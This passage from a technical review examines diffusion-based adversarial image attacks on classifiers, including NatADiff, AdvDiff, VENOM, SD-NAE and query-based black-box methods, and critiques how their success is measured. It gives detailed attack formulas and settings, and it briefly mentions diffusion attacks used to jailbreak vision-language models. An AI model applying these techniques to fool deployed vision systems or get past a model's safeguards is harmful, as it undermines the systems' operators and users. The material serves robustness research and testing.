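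$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2 m_a m_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(m_a^2 + m_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical images score 1.

Dai and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.03 and an SSIM of 0.96 for AdvDiff on ImageNet, which would make the attacked images nearly indistinguishable from their references. However, they never state what the references were. They were most likely unguided images from the same noise, because the appendix shows AdvDiff's "perturbations" of benign images, which are described as imperceptible. But AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, has an LPIPS of 0.72 and an SSIM of 0.21 in the same table, far too poor for a comparison with its own source images. Either the references differ between rows or the table contains a mistake, so these figures don't establish whether AdvDiff's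 changes are imperceptible.

*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) provides a clearer comparison between unguided images and those from a version of AdvDiff rebuilt on Stable Diffusion. The AdvDiff images scored 0.076 on LPIPS and 0.854 on SSIM, so they were close to the unguided ones, though less so than in Dai's results. Some were badly distorted, so the objection holds better for typical AdvDiff images than for all of them. Neither measure shows that the changes would fit within a pixel budget, and Collins and colleagues support that part of their claim with example pictures instead of measured distances.

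Their test with image transformations is stronger evidence. A faint perturbation often stops working when someone crops or rotates the image. They averaged ResNet-50's probabilities over cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of each picture and counted the errors again:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Misclassified (%) | After transformations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4 | 14.5 |
| Plain guidance, random wrong class | 99.6 | 35.2 |
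| Plain guidance, similar wrong class | 99.9 | 65.8 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3 | 96.6 |

Even the remaining 35.2% probably includes many errors that guidance did not cause. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of unguided Stable Diffusion images, even after they dropped more than half of the ImageNet labels because the generated images did not match them reliably. A hidden perturbation therefore seems to explain most of plain guidance's success when the wrong class is chosen at random. The objection is weaker when the wrong class resembles the intended one, since about two thirds of those images still fooled the classifier.

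### How NatADiff adds visible features

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to put visible features of the wrong class into the picture. It changes the guidance in four ways.

It first weakens the part of the gradient that produces hidden perturbations. At each guided step, it estimates the clean image $\hat x_0$ with Tweedie's formula, applies $K$ transformations $T_k$ such as crops and rotations, and averages the classifier's raw scores $h$:

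$$\bar h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(T_k(\hat x_0)), \qquad g = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_{y_a}(\bar h), \qquad \hat g = \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Here $p_{y_a}(\bar h)$ is the probability of the wrong label $y_a$ computed from the averaged scores. A pattern that works only at one exact alignment contributes little to the average, while a recognisable shape contributes in every version. Dividing by the length of $g$ also makes the size of the push depend only on the scale and the noise level, whereas AdvDiff's push fades as the classifier becomes confident in the wrong label.

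The second change, which Collins and colleagues call adversarial boundary guidance, uses a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". Let $v_y$ be the noise prediction for the intended class minus the prediction without a prompt, and let $v_{\text{both}}$ be the same difference for the combined prompt. The noise prediction that the sampler uses becomes

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + (1-\kappa)\,\omega\, v_y + \kappa\,\rho\, v_{\text{both}} - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat g.$$

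The parameter $\kappa$ ($\mu$ in the paper) sets how far the image moves towards the combined prompt. With the chosen $\omega = \rho = 7.5$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, the intended class gets a weight of 6 and the combined prompt gets 1.5.

Suppose that for one latent number the network predicts 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 for "burger" and 0.25 for "banana and burger". The first three terms give $0.20 + 6 \times 0.10 + 1.5 \times 0.05 = 0.875$, compared with 0.95 for "burger" alone. The classifier's gradient has a total length of 1 here, so its scale of $s = 50$ can't be compared directly with AdvDiff's 0.7. If the gradient were spread evenly over the 16,384 latent numbers of a standard Stable Diffusion image, each entry would be 1/128. At a noise level where $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} = 0.8$, the last term would then change the prediction by about 0.31.

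This steering can damage the picture, so the third change gives the diffusion model more chances to repair it. In "time-travel sampling", the sampler takes a denoising step, adds fresh noise to return to the previous level, and denoises again. NatADiff makes five passes through each step between noise levels 800 and 500 on a scale of 1,000. About 60 of its 200 sampling steps fall in that range, so one attempt takes roughly 440 denoising steps with three noise predictions each.

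Finally, when the attack can aim for any wrong label, NatADiff picks a class that resembles the intended one. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to turn each class name into a vector, then selects the other class whose name has the highest cosine similarity to the intended one. The printed algorithm mistakenly takes the lowest similarity, but the formula in the main text is correct. Targeting a similar class makes the attack easier but can lead to trivial errors, such as confusing two similar dog breeds.

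Classifier guidance starts at noise level 700. The scale $s$ is 50 for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 and 100 for ViT-H. If the classifier does not give the finished image the chosen label, NatADiff raises $s$ and tries again, up to five attempts in total. The average image took 103 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

### What the tests and ablations show

Across 2,000 images per test, NatADiff's white-box success rates ran from 96.9% to 98.5% with random wrong classes and from 99.3% to 99.6% with similar ones. Plain guidance did about as well, so NatADiff's advantage is in the kind of error it finds, which survives image transformations far more often and transfers better to other classifiers. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible artifacts inflated NatADiff's 98.5% rate against ViT-H.

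NatADiff behaved similarly on photographs of pet breeds, where the differences between classes are small. It fooled the three target classifiers 95.7% to 100% of the time, with five images per breed in each test.

The ablations suggest that the combined prompt contributes less than its prominence in the paper implies. When images were made against ResNet-50 with random wrong classes as targets, plain guidance fooled nine classifiers, including ResNet-50, 39.0% of the time on average. NatADiff without the combined prompt reached 52.1%, and the full method 56.8%. Most of the gain came from the other changes, including the timing of the guidance, since plain guidance acted only in the last fifth of the noise levels, when little more than fine detail could change. Removing the transformations from the full method lowered the average to 48.7% but raised the white-box success rate from 96.9% to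 98.7%, as one would expect if their removal let hidden perturbations back in.

Retries also seem to matter a great deal. In a separate test with 50 images per setting, a scale of 50 fooled ResNet-50 only 62% of the time, compared with 96.9% in the main experiment with the same listed settings. The paper does not explain the gap, but the smaller test probably ran without retries. Raising the scale to 200 increased the rate to 96%. The wording of the combined prompt mattered much less, with averages ranging from 54.7% to 62.4% across eight versions.

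Collins and colleagues also plot ResNet-50's internal features for 12 pairs of classes and find that NatADiff's images fall between the real images of the two classes. This is weak evidence that the images visibly mix the two classes, because the features come from the classifier under attack, and a hidden perturbation that changes its prediction would move them too.

### When both classes appear in the picture

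Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the average misclassification rate from 52.1% to 69.5%. It also produced flipped-label images and images containing both classes. Images with both classes are harder to judge, because a classifier that must output one label is not clearly wrong to output "banana" for an image of a burger and a banana.

The useful cases are pictures that contain something associated with the wrong class but no example of that class. Collins and colleagues give a real photograph from ImageNet-A in which ResNet-50 classifies a school bus as a snowplow. The gradient for "snowplow" is strongest around the bus and the snowbanks beside the road. The label is clearly wrong, and the visible content explains the error. The label would be defensible if a snowplow stood behind the bus.

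Blended objects, such as a tiger with the texture of toilet paper, are a middle ground. People may still say "tiger", but they may be choosing the nearest word for an object they have never seen. A picture is not a fair test when reasonable viewers would accept the classifier's answer, even if most would name the intended class first.

Collins and colleagues chose $\kappa = 0.2$ partly because they saw no such double or flipped pictures at that setting. They then showed 22 people 60 images each, drawn from 148 easily recognised classes. Participants reported the intended class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. The study did not offer "both" as an answer, so a picture with two objects could still count as a success. A better study would ask people to name everything they see and exclude any picture in which they also name the classifier's answer.

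### Changing the meaning of the class word

*SD-NAE*, which adjusts the embedding (the numerical representation) of the class word, can also change the visible content. Haque, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\hat e}\ -\ell\big(f(G(z;\hat e)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, R(\hat e, e),$$

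where $e$ is the original embedding, $\hat e$ the adjusted one, $G$ the generator and $\ell$ the classifier's loss on the intended class. They call $R$ the cosine similarity, but minimising similarity would push the two embeddings apart. It has to be a distance, such as one minus the similarity.

The weakness of this search is that it changes the input that determines what the generator draws, so only the penalty $R$ works to keep the image in the intended class. In Haque and colleagues' tests, the images drifted as the search continued, and those that began with prompts for a hamster, a monarch butterfly and a fountain ended up showing a person, a tiger and a forest.

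Their own method, SD-MIAE, adds a second stage. They compared it with SD-NAE on 100 images from ten classes that ResNet-50 recognises well, using 25 updates to the embedding, and checked by hand that each misclassified image still showed its class. SD-NAE succeeded on 44% of images and SD-MIAE on 79%, compared with an error rate of 4% without an attack. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, SD-NAE succeeded on 0% and SD-MIAE on 7%.

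The second stage doesn't touch the embedding. It changes the pixels of the generated image:

$$m \leftarrow \gamma m + \frac{\nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\text{sign}(m),$$

where $\gamma$ is the momentum factor and $N$ the number of steps. Momentum carries over the direction of earlier gradients, which makes the updates steadier. The total change to any pixel value can reach $\epsilon = 0.2$, more than six times the usual 8/255. When Haque and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0, the rate fell back to 44%, so the whole improvement depends on an ordinary pixel attack. SD-MIAE may keep more images in their class because the pixel attack succeeds before the embedding has moved far, but it does so by bringing back the perturbation that Collins and colleagues wanted to remove.

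### Switching guidance off early

VENOM applies guidance during sampling, with two additions. It replaces each step's gradient $g_t$ with a running average, $v_t = \gamma v_{t+1} + (1-\gamma) g_t$, where $\gamma = 0.5$, and adds a multiple of $v_t$ to the latent. It also switches guidance off as soon as the decoded image gets the wrong label, and back on if later denoising restores the correct one. If two complete rounds fail, guidance stays on.

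Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated five images for each of 466 ImageNet labels and fooled ResNet-50 on 99.2% of the images. In the same test, AdvDiff reached 98.8%, SD-NAE 55.2% and AdvDiffuser 31.4%. AdvDiffuser's rate is barely above the 28% error rate on unguided images, but its own paper reports nearly 100%, so the reimplementation may understate the method's success rate. Nobody checked whether the counted images matched their labels. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues estimate that nearly half of the SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser images were invalid. They conclude that only white-box rates are reliable without human checks, but invalid images inflate white-box rates too.

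Most of the improvement in image quality came from the switch. FID, measured against the unguided images, fell from 36.1 to 15.1 with the switch alone, to 32.5 with momentum alone and to 14.5 with both. Of the four methods, VENOM produced the images closest to their unguided versions, with an LPIPS of 0.058 and an SSIM of 0.877. SD-NAE's images were the furthest away, with an LPIPS of 0.56 and an SSIM of 0.25.

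VENOM stops at the classifier's first wrong answer, which favours the smallest change that works, and that change is likely to be a hidden perturbation. VENOM is therefore a good way to fool a classifier while keeping the intended class, but a poor way to find errors in visible content. SD-NAE makes visible changes but often loses the class. Of the methods that use the target's gradient, NatADiff has the best evidence of avoiding both problems.

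### Searching over ordinary prompts

A tester can also leave the sampler and the embeddings alone and search for descriptions that cause trouble. No classifier gradient enters the picture, so there is no hidden perturbation to worry about. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, automate the search:

1. Give a text-to-image model a class label, generate a large number of pictures and classify them.
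2. Have a captioning model describe the pictures that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Generate new pictures from each description and check whether they cause more errors than expected.

The third step separates systematic errors from chance. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of generated pictures of a class wrong, and the tester makes 100 new pictures for one description. Even if the description has no effect on the error rate, ten or more errors would occur about 3% of the time. Among 500 such descriptions, about 14 would reach that count, so the tester should confirm the descriptions with the most errors on another fresh batch of pictures.

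Wiles and colleagues used the procedure on ImageNet classifiers to find specific failures and spurious correlations, and built large adversarial datasets aimed at particular architectures. The failures also occurred on images from other generators and on real photographs from Google Image Search. This transfer is better evidence than any similarity score, because a fault in one generator would be unlikely to reappear in real photographs.

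*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) describes PromptAttack, a method for finding errors on unusual combinations of properties, which may be rare in an ordinary test set. Six properties with five values each already give 15,625 prompts. The paper lists allpairspy, a tool for pairwise testing, among its software. Pairwise testing chooses prompts so that every pair of values from different properties appears together at least once, which can take as few as 25 prompts in this example. However, it may miss an error that occurs only when three particular values are combined. PromptAttack found systematic errors both on benchmarks built for the purpose and in multi-class image classifiers. The paper says future work needs more controllable and reliable image synthesis.

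Prompt searches can also produce a fixed test set. *ImageNet-D* (2024) uses language to steer Stable Diffusion towards realistic pictures with varied backgrounds that vision models get wrong. Its examples include failures of CLIP. Collecting real photographs under controlled conditions takes far more human work, and the images in an earlier synthetic benchmark, made by pasting objects onto new backgrounds, looked unrealistic. But we cannot use a set built to make models fail to estimate how often they fail on ordinary pictures.

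Ordinary prompts don't guarantee correct labels either. "Drake" can mean a duck or a musician, and "black widow" can mean a spider or a film character. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues removed both labels because they are ambiguous. Before they filtered the labels, ResNet-50's prediction matched the prompt for only 40% of unguided pictures. A search that keeps pictures whose predictions don't match the prompt will also collect the generator's mistakes, so people still need to label the pictures.

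## Testing a classifier whose gradients are not available

Most of the attacks described so far follow the target's gradient, so they need its weights. A tester who can only submit images and see the outputs can make images against a surrogate classifier and then try them on the target. This transfer test needs only one query per finished image, but it finds only mistakes that the two classifiers share. Alternatively, the tester can query the target while making each image and use the returned scores to choose the next change, as the gradient-free GAN searches do. This takes hundreds of queries per image, but it can find mistakes that only the target makes.

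### Transfer from a surrogate

Song and colleagues made MNIST images against one classifier, the surrogate, kept those in which paid workers saw the intended digit, and tested them on other classifiers. Accuracy fell by varying amounts. A certified classifier whose architecture the attacker did not know lost 35.2 percentage points. Mislabeled images cannot explain that drop, because the workers had already confirmed the labels. But the surrogate got all of these images wrong, so most of its errors did not carry over.

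Dai and colleagues made ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50 and counted any wrong answer from four other networks as a success. They did not have people check the labels. The figures are percentages misclassified:

| Target | AdvDiff, untargeted | AdvDiff, targeted | Song's search on BigGAN | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 52.0 | 20.5 | 30.8 | 32.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 42.7 | 14.9 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
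| ViT-B | 36.0 | 17.8 | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| BEiT | 81.5 | 78.8 | 69.4 | 45.3 |

Untargeted AdvDiff transferred two to three times as well as the targeted version to every network except BEiT. Targeted AdvDiff did worse than AutoAttack on the two convolutional networks, ResNet-152 and Inception-v3. A targeted attack has to push the image towards one wrong label, and the changes that achieve this on the surrogate may not work on another network. Dai and colleagues suggest that nearly all networks share the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which DiffAttack and AdvDiffuser use. But untargeted AdvDiff also keeps changing the image after the attack has succeeded, and some of its extra transfer may come from poorer image quality, since its FID is 22.8 compared with 16.2 for the targeted version.

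Collins and colleagues report the highest transfer rates of the three studies. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NatADiff's average success rate was 68.2%, compared with 45.7% for plain guidance and 18.4% for AutoAttack. Those averages cover nine classifiers, one of which is ResNet-50 itself. Leaving it out gives the actual transfer rates:

| Attack made against ResNet-50 | Average over all nine (%) | Average over the other eight (%) |
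|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| AutoAttack | 18.4 | 8.2 |
| DiffAttack | 47.2 | 41.6 |
| Plain guidance, similar wrong class | 45.7 | 38.9 |
| ACA | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 68.2 | 64.3 |

The correction matters most for AutoAttack, which hardly transfers. NatADiff stays well ahead. When the wrong classes were random instead of similar, its success rate on the other eight classifiers was 51.8%, compared with 31.4% for plain guidance. ViT-H, the largest network in the test, was the hardest to fool, but it still misclassified 45.3% of NatADiff's similar-class images. Transfer was weaker on pet breeds, where NatADiff images made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 37.3% of the time and a vision transformer 35.7%. For plain guidance, the rates were 19.5% and 16.8%.

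### What a high transfer rate means

Collins and colleagues attribute high transfer to shared context. Classifiers trained on similar photographs learn the same shortcuts, even when their architectures differ. If most pictures of sharks show the sea, several networks may treat the sea as evidence for "shark" and misclassify a shark lying on sand. An image that exploits such a shortcut should fool all of them, unlike a faint perturbation fitted to one network's weights.

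Adversarial images may instead transfer between classifiers because they are unclear or unusual enough that any classifier would struggle with them. An image of a blurred or half-formed object would transfer very well, but that would not show that the classifiers share a shortcut.

Several results favour this second explanation, at least for part of the errors. Classifiers get many generated images wrong without any attack, so the 5.7% error rate on photographs is the wrong baseline. Collins and colleagues ran NatADiff with its classifier guidance weakened until it fooled ResNet-50 on only 38% of images, and the other eight classifiers still misclassified 33% on average. That test used only 50 images and kept the combined prompt, but 33% is about the same as the 31.4% for plain guidance with random wrong classes. The plain guidance attack may therefore have hardly transferred to other classifiers.

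With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AutoAttack fooled ResNet-152 on 32.5% of images in Dai's test and 10.0% in Collins's. Dai and colleagues started from generated pictures and Collins and colleagues from photographs, which probably explains much of the gap. BEiT misclassified 78% to 82% of the images from every diffusion attack in the study, which suggests a problem with the pictures or with how the researchers ran BEiT.

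The highest transfer rate in Collins's paper also comes from its lowest-quality images. NatADiff images made against ViT-H with random wrong classes fooled the other eight classifiers 70.0% of the time, but they had an FID of 88.0 and visible artifacts that inflated the success rate.

Poor image quality does not fully explain the transfer results. With ResNet-50 and similar wrong classes, NatADiff and plain guidance had nearly equal FIDs (51.4 and 50.2), yet NatADiff transferred 25 points better. Wrong labels can't account for most of its 64.3% transfer rate either, if the label study is representative, because people failed to see the intended class in only 9% of the images. But that study used only easily recognised classes. Similar-class targeting often pairs classes such as two dog breeds, and a picture that blends two breeds may have no clear label. Shared visual features probably cause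 a good part of NatADiff's advantage, but the 64.3% does not measure how much classifiers share a reliance on context.

Three additions to a transfer test would help to separate the explanations:

- Generate each image again from the same noise without guidance, and subtract the target's error rate on those images.
- Record which wrong label the target gives. If the networks share a shortcut, they should often agree on the same wrong class, while unclear images should produce scattered answers. The success rates above count any wrong label.
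- Remove the suspected context, such as the snowbank beside a school bus, and see whether both the surrogate and the target recover.

### Querying the target during sampling

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, from November 2026, replaces the surrogate with queries. It starts from a photograph and needs the target's class probabilities:

1. Invert the photograph through the last 5 of Stable Diffusion's 20 sampling steps.
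2. Add small random changes to the latent, decode each version and submit it to the target. The most probable wrong label is the runner-up, $y_a$.
3. Use the returned probabilities to estimate which direction makes $y_a$ more probable, and move the latent that way.
4. Take one denoising step and repeat the queries, finishing with a round on the fully denoised latent.

The paper adapts six existing ways of choosing the direction. The strongest, ZOsignSGD, measures slopes along random directions. Let $S(z)$ be the logarithm of the target's probability for $y_a$ on the image decoded from latent $z$. For $q$ random directions $u_k$ and a small distance $d$, the estimate is

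$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\,d} \sum_{k=1}^{q} \left[S(z + d\,u_k) - S(z)\right] u_k.$$

With $d = 0.05$, a direction that raises $S$ from −4.0 to −3.9 has a slope of 2, which is its weight in the average. The attack then adds 0.05 to each latent number whose entry in $\hat g$ is positive and subtracts 0.05 from each whose entry is negative. No number may move by more than 0.1 in one round.

The estimate is very rough. With 30 directions and, say, 3,000 latent numbers, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about $\sqrt{30/3000} = 0.1$. It still works because each step changes all the numbers at once. At the same budget, the targets' average accuracy was 21.3% under ZOsignSGD and 79.6% under SimBA, which changes one number at a time.

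Two optional kinds of guidance use the scores to change the denoising as well. Adaptive-target guidance adds the runner-up class to the noise prediction:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \omega\left[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right] + s\left[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y_a) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right].$$

This takes one extra query per step to find the current runner-up class. It resembles NatADiff's combined prompt, except that the wrong class comes from the target's outputs. The attack uses $\omega = 2.5$ with $s = 1.5$ or $2.5$, and at $s = 2.5$ the wrong class gets the same weight as the right one. The guidance acts only in the last quarter of sampling, when the image's layout is already set, but it can still add features of the wrong class.

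Target-search guidance adjusts the numerical representation of the original prompt without naming another class. At each denoising step, it makes 60 small random changes to that representation, uses the target classifier to score the estimated clean image for each, and takes one signed step in the best estimated direction. It also queries the target once for the unchanged prompt, for a total of 61 queries per denoising step.

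### What the queries buy

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven target models: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor attention. The table gives the targets' average accuracy after each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The transfer results are averages over surrogates. APA-GC is a version of the preference-alignment attack mentioned earlier, and the query attacks all use ZOsignSGD.

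| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy left (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| ACA, transfer | 0 | 38.6 | 64.8 |
| NatADiff, transfer | 0 | 34.3 | 66.1 |
| APA-GC, transfer | 0 | 17.7 | 72.0 |
| Latent changes only | 360 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| With adaptive target, $s = 1.5$ | 365 | 14.6 | 62.8 |
| With target search | 665 | 15.4 | 60.1 |
| Latent changes only | 720 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
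| With adaptive target, $s = 2.5$ | 725 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

The query budget is an upper limit, because each round stops once it finds a misclassified image. With six rounds, 60 queries per round gives a budget of 360. In a separate test on ResNet-50 and ViT-B, accuracy fell from 53.9% with 180 queries per image to 22.4% with 360 and 7.4% with 1,440. Testing 1,000 photographs at 720 queries each could need 720,000 calls, which matters if the target is a paid or rate-limited service. Computing time is less of a problem, since the 360-query attack took about 10 seconds per image on an L40 graphics card, compared with 90 for NatADiff and 115 for ACA.

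Target search looks less useful when its own queries are counted. With ZOsignSGD, using 720 queries on the latent gave lower classifier accuracy and a slightly better FID than splitting 665 between the latent and the prompt. The split helped SimBA, lowering accuracy to 55.0%, compared with 70.8% when a similar number of queries went only to the latent. Adaptive-target guidance needs far fewer queries, but the paper reports no human check of the labels. The strongest result in the table also comes from the setting most likely to change what the picture shows.

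Four adversarially trained networks did not resist the attack much better. Without either kind of guidance, the attack reduced their average accuracy from 83.2% to 15.5% with 360 queries and to 9.6% with 720.

Access to probabilities made a large difference. Latent-HSJA, an attack that receives only the top label, left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries, compared with 20.8% for ZOsignSGD, which uses probabilities. With 7,200 queries, Latent-HSJA did worse, leaving accuracy at 45.2%. It moves each image along the decision boundary towards the original photograph, and many images return to the correct class once saved as 8-bit files. Testers should therefore count errors on the saved file instead of the image in memory.

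These query attacks probably find hidden perturbations more than visible content that the classifier gets wrong. After the 360-query attack, the peak signal-to-noise ratio against the original photograph was 23.3 decibels, a typical change of 0.07 per pixel value. After SimBA, which had almost no success, it was 24.5 decibels, or 0.06. Most of the difference from the original must therefore come from inverting and rebuilding the photograph. If the two changes are independent, the attack itself adds about 0.03, close to the usual budget of 8/255. The paper's own examples also change mainly in fine texture. Querying is a good way to measure how easily a particular target fails, while NatADiff images made with a surrogate are more likely to show the tester a visible cause of the failure.

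### Vision-language models

A vision-language model relates images to text, and many can answer questions about a picture. In their 2026 survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed list ten papers on diffusion-based attacks against these models and describe this work as jailbreaking. A jailbreak succeeds when the input makes the model produce something its developers meant to block, so the success rate does not measure how often the model misreads a clear picture. Alotaibi and Ahmed also find that diffusion-based attacks still fall short against closed frontier models, the most capable models with private weights.

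The closest evidence on misclassification is the ImageNet-D pictures that fooled CLIP. A model that answers in free text is harder to test because it can give a correct answer that isn't one of ImageNet's labels, such as "dog" for a picture of a beagle. The tester therefore has to give the model a fixed list of choices or decide in advance which answers count as correct. A service that returns only text also rules out the score-based attack, so the tester has to use a transfer attack or a search that relies only on the model's answers.

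## Counting successes correctly

Most papers on generated adversarial images count a success whenever the classifier's label differs from the intended class. That count can include four different outcomes:

- A true classifier error. People see the intended class and the classifier names another.
- A flipped-label image. The generator drew the class that the classifier names, so the classifier is right.
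- An unrecognisable image. People cannot assign it to any class, so the classifier had no correct answer to give.
- An error without an attack. People see the intended class, but the classifier would have got the picture wrong with the attack switched off.

An error of the last kind is still an unrestricted adversarial example, but the attack did not cause it. Viewers cannot tell this from the attacked image alone, so the tester has to generate a second image from the same starting point without the attack. Occasionally people see a third class, neither the intended one nor the one the classifier predicts, which means that both the generator and the classifier have failed.

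Separating the outcomes can change how two attacks compare. Against LeNet on MNIST, AdvDiff had a success rate of 94.2% and Song's GAN search had 88.5%. In the user study by Dai and colleagues, people marked 10.2% of AdvDiff's images and 42.5% of the GAN search's as having flipped labels. If those shares hold for all the counted images, the success rates fall to about 85% and 51%. This correction is rough because the study was small and asked people to look for flipped labels, which may have made them mark too many.

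Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such failures don't show up in a success rate, and they use image-quality scores to find them. Those scores can identify distorted pictures, but a sharp picture of the wrong class may score well, so people still have to label the images.

### Song's label check

Song and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label the images. Each page showed ten images, each with a button for every possible label. Workers could also click "N/A" if an image did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. Five workers labelled each image, and Song and colleagues took the majority vote as its true label. When they tried the procedure on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels.

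Offering viewers every label is a strength, because an unclear image is easier to classify when there are only two classes to consider. Collins and colleagues asked only whether an image contained the true class, the adversarial class or neither. Their label-flip rate of 9% also includes the 2% of answers that named neither class.

The 99.6% is good evidence that the workers could read clean digits, but not that they used the N/A button correctly, because every MNIST digit is legitimate. The workers disagreed more about the adversarial images. All five chose the same label for only about half of them, though this varied somewhat between datasets.

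A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. If each of five workers independently chose the right label 87% of the time, all five would be right on 50% of images, but the majority would be right on 98%. Real disagreements are not independent because they cluster on unclear images, where one different worker could reverse a three-to-two vote. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that requires the judges to be unanimous instead.

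### What the denominator leaves out

Song's attack restarts until it produces a misclassified image, so the workers saw only misclassified images. In the test on two certified classifiers, they saw 1,000 for each digit. The reported success rate is the share of these images in which the majority saw the intended digit. It measures how often the attack's output is valid, not how often an attempt works.

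The overall rates were 86.6% and 88.8%, but for the digit 1 they were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The next lowest rates were for 7, at 80.8% and 81.4%. Song and colleagues do not explain the low rates for 1. Their table merges flipped digits, other wrong digits and N/A votes, so it does not show what the failed 1s looked like.

The restarts offer a plausible explanation. Let $e$ be the chance that one attempt produces a true classifier error, and $g$ the chance that the generator fails and the classifier's label differs from the intended class. If the attack keeps only misclassified images, the share that people confirm is

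$$\frac{e}{e+g}.$$

Suppose that for an 8, $e$ is 9% and $g$ is 1%, so people confirm 90% of the images. A 1 is usually a single stroke, and a classifier may rarely misread a clear example. If $e$ is only 1% for a 1 and $g$ is still 1%, people confirm 50%. Collecting 1,000 misclassified images would take about 10,000 attempts for the 8 and 50,000 for the 1, but the reported rate doesn't include this difference. A far weaker classifier, with $e$ at 90% and $g$ at 10%, would also have a reported rate of 90%.

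This way of counting could produce a high success rate without any attack. The first certified classifier gets 4.2% of ordinary MNIST digits wrong. If its error rate on generated digits were similar, a tester could generate digits at random, keep the roughly one in 24 that it misclassified, and show those to the workers. The success rate would be high as long as most of those digits were legible.

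### The argument for blaming the classifier

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that, when the classifier disagrees with the intended class, the classifier is more likely to be at fault than the generator. They start with a linear function that turns $m$ inputs into $n$ outputs through a matrix of weights $W$. Let $A$ be the largest possible average change per output when no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. If the weights are independent and none is larger than $K$ in size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

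$$A \le \epsilon K m\left(1 + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log 2 + \log(1/\delta)/m}{n}}\right).$$

The limit on the right gets smaller with fewer inputs or more outputs. A generator might turn 100 latent numbers into 784 pixels, while a digit classifier turns 784 pixels into 10 scores. With $K = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 11 for the generator and 161 for the classifier. Song and colleagues conclude that the generator should be more stable than the classifier, so a small latent change that alters the predicted label is more likely to have fooled the classifier than to have changed the picture's class.

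Real networks are not linear, so Song and colleagues approximate each network by a linear function around each input and assume that the weights of these approximations are also independent and bounded. They call their assumptions relatively strong and say that they have not rigorously proved the non-linear case.

The inequality also proves less than it seems to. Each output is a sum of $m$ terms, and changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ changes each term by at most $\epsilon K$, so no output can change by more than $\epsilon K m$. This limit holds even if the weights aren't independent, and it is tighter than the published one, which multiplies it by a factor greater than 1. The benefit of having many outputs comes entirely from that unnecessary factor. The simpler limits are 10 for the generator and 78.4 for the classifier, but comparing upper limits doesn't establish which network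 changes more.

The comparison also makes doubtful assumptions. It gives both networks the same $K$ and assumes that the generator's weights are independent, which is unlikely because neighbouring pixels in a generated digit tend to change together. A small average change in the pixels can also change what people see, as when a short bar turns a 1 into a 7.

More importantly, the argument leaves out how often each network is wrong. As a classifier improves, generator failures make up a growing share of the disagreements. For images of the digit 1 made to fool the first certified classifier, workers rejected the intended class slightly more often than they confirmed it. In the CIFAR-10 GAN test by Maryam and colleagues, people confirmed the intended class in only 5 of 69 misclassified images.

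### The missing baseline

Even if every label is correct, showing that the attack caused an error requires a baseline of unattacked images from the same generator. Most attack papers leave this baseline out.

The "clean" error rate of 5.7% in Collins and colleagues' results comes from photographs, so it is a fair baseline for DiffAttack and ACA but not for images generated from noise. Neither the paper nor its appendices report the error rate on unguided images, and Song's and Dai's papers also omit this baseline for their own attacks.

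The closest substitute is Collins's small test of weakened guidance. When guidance targeted ViT-H at the weakest setting, ViT-H misclassified 30% of the images and the other eight classifiers misclassified 28.5% on average. Effective guidance should fool its target more often than the other classifiers, so the guidance probably had little effect here. An error rate near 29% may therefore come mostly from the generator and the prompt that names both classes.

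Other researchers have measured classifiers on generated images directly, usually to evaluate the generator. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, made ten pictures for each of 861 ImageNet classes. *Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning Approaches Applied to Facial Expressions Recognition* (2024) used a GAN to make 150 faces for each of seven expressions. The table adds the earlier figures from Beerens and colleagues for digits and from Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues for ResNet-50:

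| Images generated without an attack | Classifier | Misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, diffusion model | LeNet-style network | 0.5 |
| Faces, GAN | VGG19 | 6 |
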